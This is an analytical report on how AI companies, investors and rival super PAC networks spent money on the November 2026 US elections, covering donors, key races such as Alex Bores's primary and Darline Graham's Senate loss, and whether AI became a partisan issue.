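Before the elections of 3 November 2026, AI companies, their executives and their investors spent tens of millions of dollars to influence who would sit in Congress and the state legislatures, which write the laws on AI. Most of the money passed through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The industry's main network supported candidates from both parties and lost the close races it entered in November. Many Democrats campaigned against AI billionaires, and AI became more partisan among politicians, though less clearly among voters.

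### A method from the crypto industry

Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest political network, started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* notes that the two share a strategist. In 2024, Fairshake spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who wanted tighter rules for crypto, and claimed credit when he lost his Senate seat.

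A group using this method raises an enormous sum, spends some of it to defeat a prominent critic and gives smaller amounts to friendly candidates in both parties. Other politicians who see this may stay quiet, even if the group never spends against them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

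The network has one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. In October 2026 it added Building the Future, for candidates who favour data centres. The network's main aim is a single federal AI law that overrides stricter state ones.

Public First, its chief opponent, has a similar structure. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads its Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, leads Defending Our Values. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) places Public First in the AI safety camp because the group thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic. It places two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, among the "AI Populists", who think the problem is who controls AI. These two groups share the concern about concentrated power, but they also wanted to make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

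### Who gave the money

Leading the Future had received $75.98 million by 14 October, according to its federal filing, as summarised in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) shows that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The four supplied about 99% of the lead committee's money.

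The network and its affiliates said they had raised a larger total, more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). An earlier claim of $125 million included nonprofit groups, according to NOTUS, and such nonprofits don't have to name their donors.

The lead committee bought no advertisements itself but passed $47 million to other committees, so adding its spending to theirs counts the same money twice. The affiliates spent $37.3 million supporting or opposing candidates for Congress, by Citation Needed's count.

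Public First's money is harder to trace. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Of the $29 million that the two party committees had received by the end of September, about $23 million came from the nonprofit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections. But a donation that covers a group's other work lets the group spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Anthropic's staff also gave directly to the super PACs, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million.

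Public First puts its midterm spending at more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its two party committees reported spending $26.4 million for and against candidates. The rest may include payments to allies, such as $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the state's law on advanced AI models.

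Meta has its own committees and has focused on state races. In June, an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, listed $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees, mainly in Texas and Illinois. Two other Meta committees, with $65 million between them, were still dormant.

Guardrails Alliance was much smaller. According to AInauten's *New Super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, Aims to Rally Tech Workers*, it had raised $5 million when it launched in June, with money from AI company employees and teachers' unions.

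The next table shows how the two largest networks divided their spending on candidates, in millions of dollars. The figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed and run to late November. The figures for Public First's party committees come from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and run to 1 December. The groups' reports on money received in the last weeks of the campaign were not due until 3 December.

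| Network | For Democrats | Against Democrats | For Republicans | Against Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 10.3 | 8.2 | 18.8 | 0 | 37.3 |
| Public First's party committees | 17.9 | 0 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 26.4 |

Public First looks like a Democratic group here because $15 million of its spending went to one Democrat, Alex Bores. In all other races, its committees spent about $2.50 supporting Republicans for every dollar supporting Democrats, compared with about $1.80 for Leading the Future. Public First spent more on Republicans than on Democrats there even if the $3 million for Wiener's supporters counts as Democratic spending.

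### Alex Bores in New York

Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the state's law on advanced AI models. When he ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future chose to make an example of him. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

The advertisements attacked Bores over his earlier job at Palantir, whose software helps immigration authorities find people to deport. Bores said he had left because of that work. Leading the Future told NOTUS that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of its donors. The industry network thus told Democratic voters that Bores had helped a technology company strengthen the state, using their fear of concentrated power against a candidate who supported AI regulation and wanted to limit such power.

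Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, another assembly member. Lasher had the support of Jerrold Nadler, the popular congressman retiring from the seat. Public First's Democratic committee spent $15.03 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Think Big spent against him. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his loss, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Big Tech's money buried him. The attacks may have hurt him, but the result doesn't show how much, nor does it show that the side with more money wins.

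The victory hurt Leading the Future in other ways. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's employees protested after the primary and that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. This seems to be a small example of Hadshar's claim that a leader who still needs workers has to take some notice of them. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

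### Darline Graham in South Carolina

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The main exception was South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham was at risk of losing in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

Leading the Future's committees spent $5.2 million on Graham's behalf, including $2.5 million from the new Building the Future committee, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and promised stronger protection for children online and schools without phones. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote.

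The nickname attacked Graham for siding with a particular industry, and Andrews's promises were mostly about children. None of this was a warning that AI could give a few people unchecked power. Carson concluded from the result that "being pro-data center can't help you". That is plausible, but Democrats also won nearly all the statewide races in Texas that night, so a Republican could have lost South Carolina regardless of their position on data centres.

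### A Florida seat where the sides crossed over

Public First, which favours regulation, spent money in the Republican primary for Florida's 25th district. Its Republican committee spent about $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and $740,000 opposing Daniel Franzese, according to Transformer. Singer won the nomination but lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat already in Congress. Leading the Future, the industry's group, had spent more than $300,000 supporting Moskowitz earlier in the year.

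In Oklahoma, both networks supported Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that Leading the Future was backing him, and Public First spent $808,000 supporting him. Trump had endorsed Hern, who was already the favourite. Each network may simply have wanted access to a future senator.

Most advertisements from AI PACs don't mention AI and discuss health care, living costs or corruption instead, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. The same donors paid for advertisements meant to make each party angrier at the other. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a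 Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom Leading the Future supported, a "MAGA warrior".

Candidates who win this way have made no promises to voters about AI, and may have made few to the donors. McAdams now favours federal guardrails on AI. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who has since won the governorship. Donalds came out in favour of state AI laws that the network's funders oppose.

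### Why the results prove so little

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) won. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First supported won. A super PAC can raise its success rate by spending small sums on politicians in safe seats, so the difference does not by itself mean that the industry spent its money better.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall win rate was 91%, although it won only slightly more than half of the races where its help might have mattered. By Gage's count, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered: Graham's and two House races, in Montana and North Carolina.

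Gage reports that every candidate opposed by the populist groups lost, including six targeted by Tomorrow Together and five by Guardrails Alliance. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican whom Sherrod Brown beat, so they had ten opponents in total, nine of them Republicans. As Gage also says, many of those nine would probably have lost anyway in an election where Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

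The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. His defeat is the best evidence that Guardrails Alliance made a difference, because a national swing to the Democrats can't explain it. But it is only one race, and the group spent money on both attacking Gomez and promoting his opponent, Angela Gonzalez-Torres.

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is surprisingly high for an issue that Blue Rose Research had ranked 29th of 39 early in the year. AI may have become much more important to voters by November, after fights over data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks. But the result may also reflect the poll's format, since it asked about AI directly and voters could call many subjects a major factor. The question also combined AI with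 data centres, so it doesn't separate voters who were angry about electricity bills from those who feared a dictatorship.

The 56% figure also doesn't measure how many people voted differently because of AI. It would include a Democrat who hates data centres and has never voted Republican. The first analyses after the election mostly counted wins and losses. A more useful analysis would follow the same voters from before the campaign, or compare places that had heavy advertising about AI with similar places that had none. In South Carolina, researchers could start by comparing Graham's result with the results of Republicans in similar states who lost support but faced no dispute over data centres.

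### Whether AI became more partisan

Before the campaign, members of both parties had defeated the ban on state AI laws, and neither party had a clear lead with voters on AI. By November, Democrats were attacking Republicans over AI. Greg Casar, the leader of the House progressives, said the new Democratic majority had to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Ed Markey promised technology executives a large number of subpoenas.

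Casar and Markey had been saying similar things for months, but their party will soon control the committees and can act on them. Democrats outside the party's progressive wing also took up the theme. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a possible presidential candidate for 2028, combined catastrophic AI risk with resentment of the very rich in his victory speech, saying that technology titans were building bunkers while warning that their own creation "risks human extinction".

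Before the election, Trump promised to win the AI race, and Mike Johnson allowed that some guardrails might be necessary. Afterwards Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" in places where the party needed it to. If Republican leaders agree with her, they could move towards regulation. They could also decide that regulation is now the Democrats' issue and leave it to them.

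When the two parties attack the rich, they also tend to target different people. Democrats who talk about oligarchs can name Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the election. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave a combined $166 million, mainly to Republican causes, according to Miller and colleagues' article. The partisan balance within Leading the Future is therefore a poor guide to its donors' wider politics. Republicans who attack elites are more likely to mean Anthropic, which Trump called "woke", or the effective altruists who some of them believe are behind AI safety groups.

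Republicans who attack AI billionaires may lose campaign money, while Democrats who do so are mostly attacking the other party's donors. The shared fear seems easiest to express for people who don't need the money. Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley attack the same men as the Democrats, but Bannon isn't running for office and Hawley isn't up for reelection until 2030.

Four of the Republicans Public First had been relying on, Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Alexandra Mealer and Singer, lost in November. They account for about 60% of what its committees spent supporting Republicans. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a Democrat behind Colorado's original AI law, won, so the AI safety movement has gained experienced allies in Congress, but only on the Democratic side.

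*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* describes much the same process for climate change, where it has gone much further. Donalds supports state AI laws, and Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, another Republican whom Public First backed, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI for nuclear risks. Voters in strongly Republican places also rejected data centres on the same day. The campaign probably made AI more partisan among fundraisers and speechwriters than among voters.

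The money may still have made a cross-party law harder to pass. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and said its supporters should seek "a broad coalition for action". His network has an interest in making that coalition hard to form. Because a minority of senators can block a bill, a super PAC can lose almost every close race and still see a bill it opposes fail. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thinks members will fear angry voters more than the industry's money. That is most likely to be true of senators facing close elections.

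### Two small groups of donors

The industry has a reasonable case for spending this money. Congress and the states are deciding how companies may develop a technology they have staked hundreds of billions of dollars on, and badly drafted laws could stop useful products. Zac Moffatt, one of Leading the Future's strategists, said in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* that the network supports candidates who understand the need for a national framework. The industry's defenders can also say that their opponents are just as well organised. Gage's tally shows $44.4 million of super PAC spending by supporters of regulation and $27.9 million by the industry's side. Citation Needed's higher figure for Leading the Future would narrow that gap but not close it.

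This defence is weak because voters heard little of it. The network could have argued in its advertisements that a national framework is good for the country, and candidates could have won or lost on the idea. Winning seats with messages about immigration or MAGA gives the donors influence over AI policy without giving voters a say in it.

Some of the same criticism applies to Public First. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and a few investors in one "incredibly small group" that is buying political influence. Critics also suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would help its business, as Citation Needed's *Public First* notes. Public First's supporters can reply that the rules would bind Anthropic too, and that having some AI money support oversight is better than having all of it opposed. But the objection to billionaires choosing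 members of Congress still applies to billionaires who worry about extinction.

The left also has practical reasons for suspicion. Public First spent $1.6 million in North Carolina to help Democratic Representative Valerie Foushee survive a primary challenge from Nida Allam, a progressive. Foushee promises federal standards for AI, so the spending made sense as AI policy, but to Allam's supporters it must have looked like a rich company protecting an incumbent from a challenger on the left.

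Both networks have been criticized for a lack of transparency, Public First about its donors and Leading the Future about its spending. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that Public First should name its donors, as Leading the Future's super PACs do, and notes that AI safety advocates ask AI companies for similar openness. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) accuses Think Big and American Mission of concealing whom they pay. Bot Mutiny reports that Sledge's investigation found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies.

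Democrats have begun to treat such groups alike. In November, according to Libnanews, the party's national committee proposed that candidates in its official 2028 presidential debates must denounce outside groups' primary advertisements for a candidate or against a Democratic rival. Advertisements about policy alone would be exempt. A candidate who ran on preventing an AI catastrophe might therefore have to denounce Public First's supportive advertisements.
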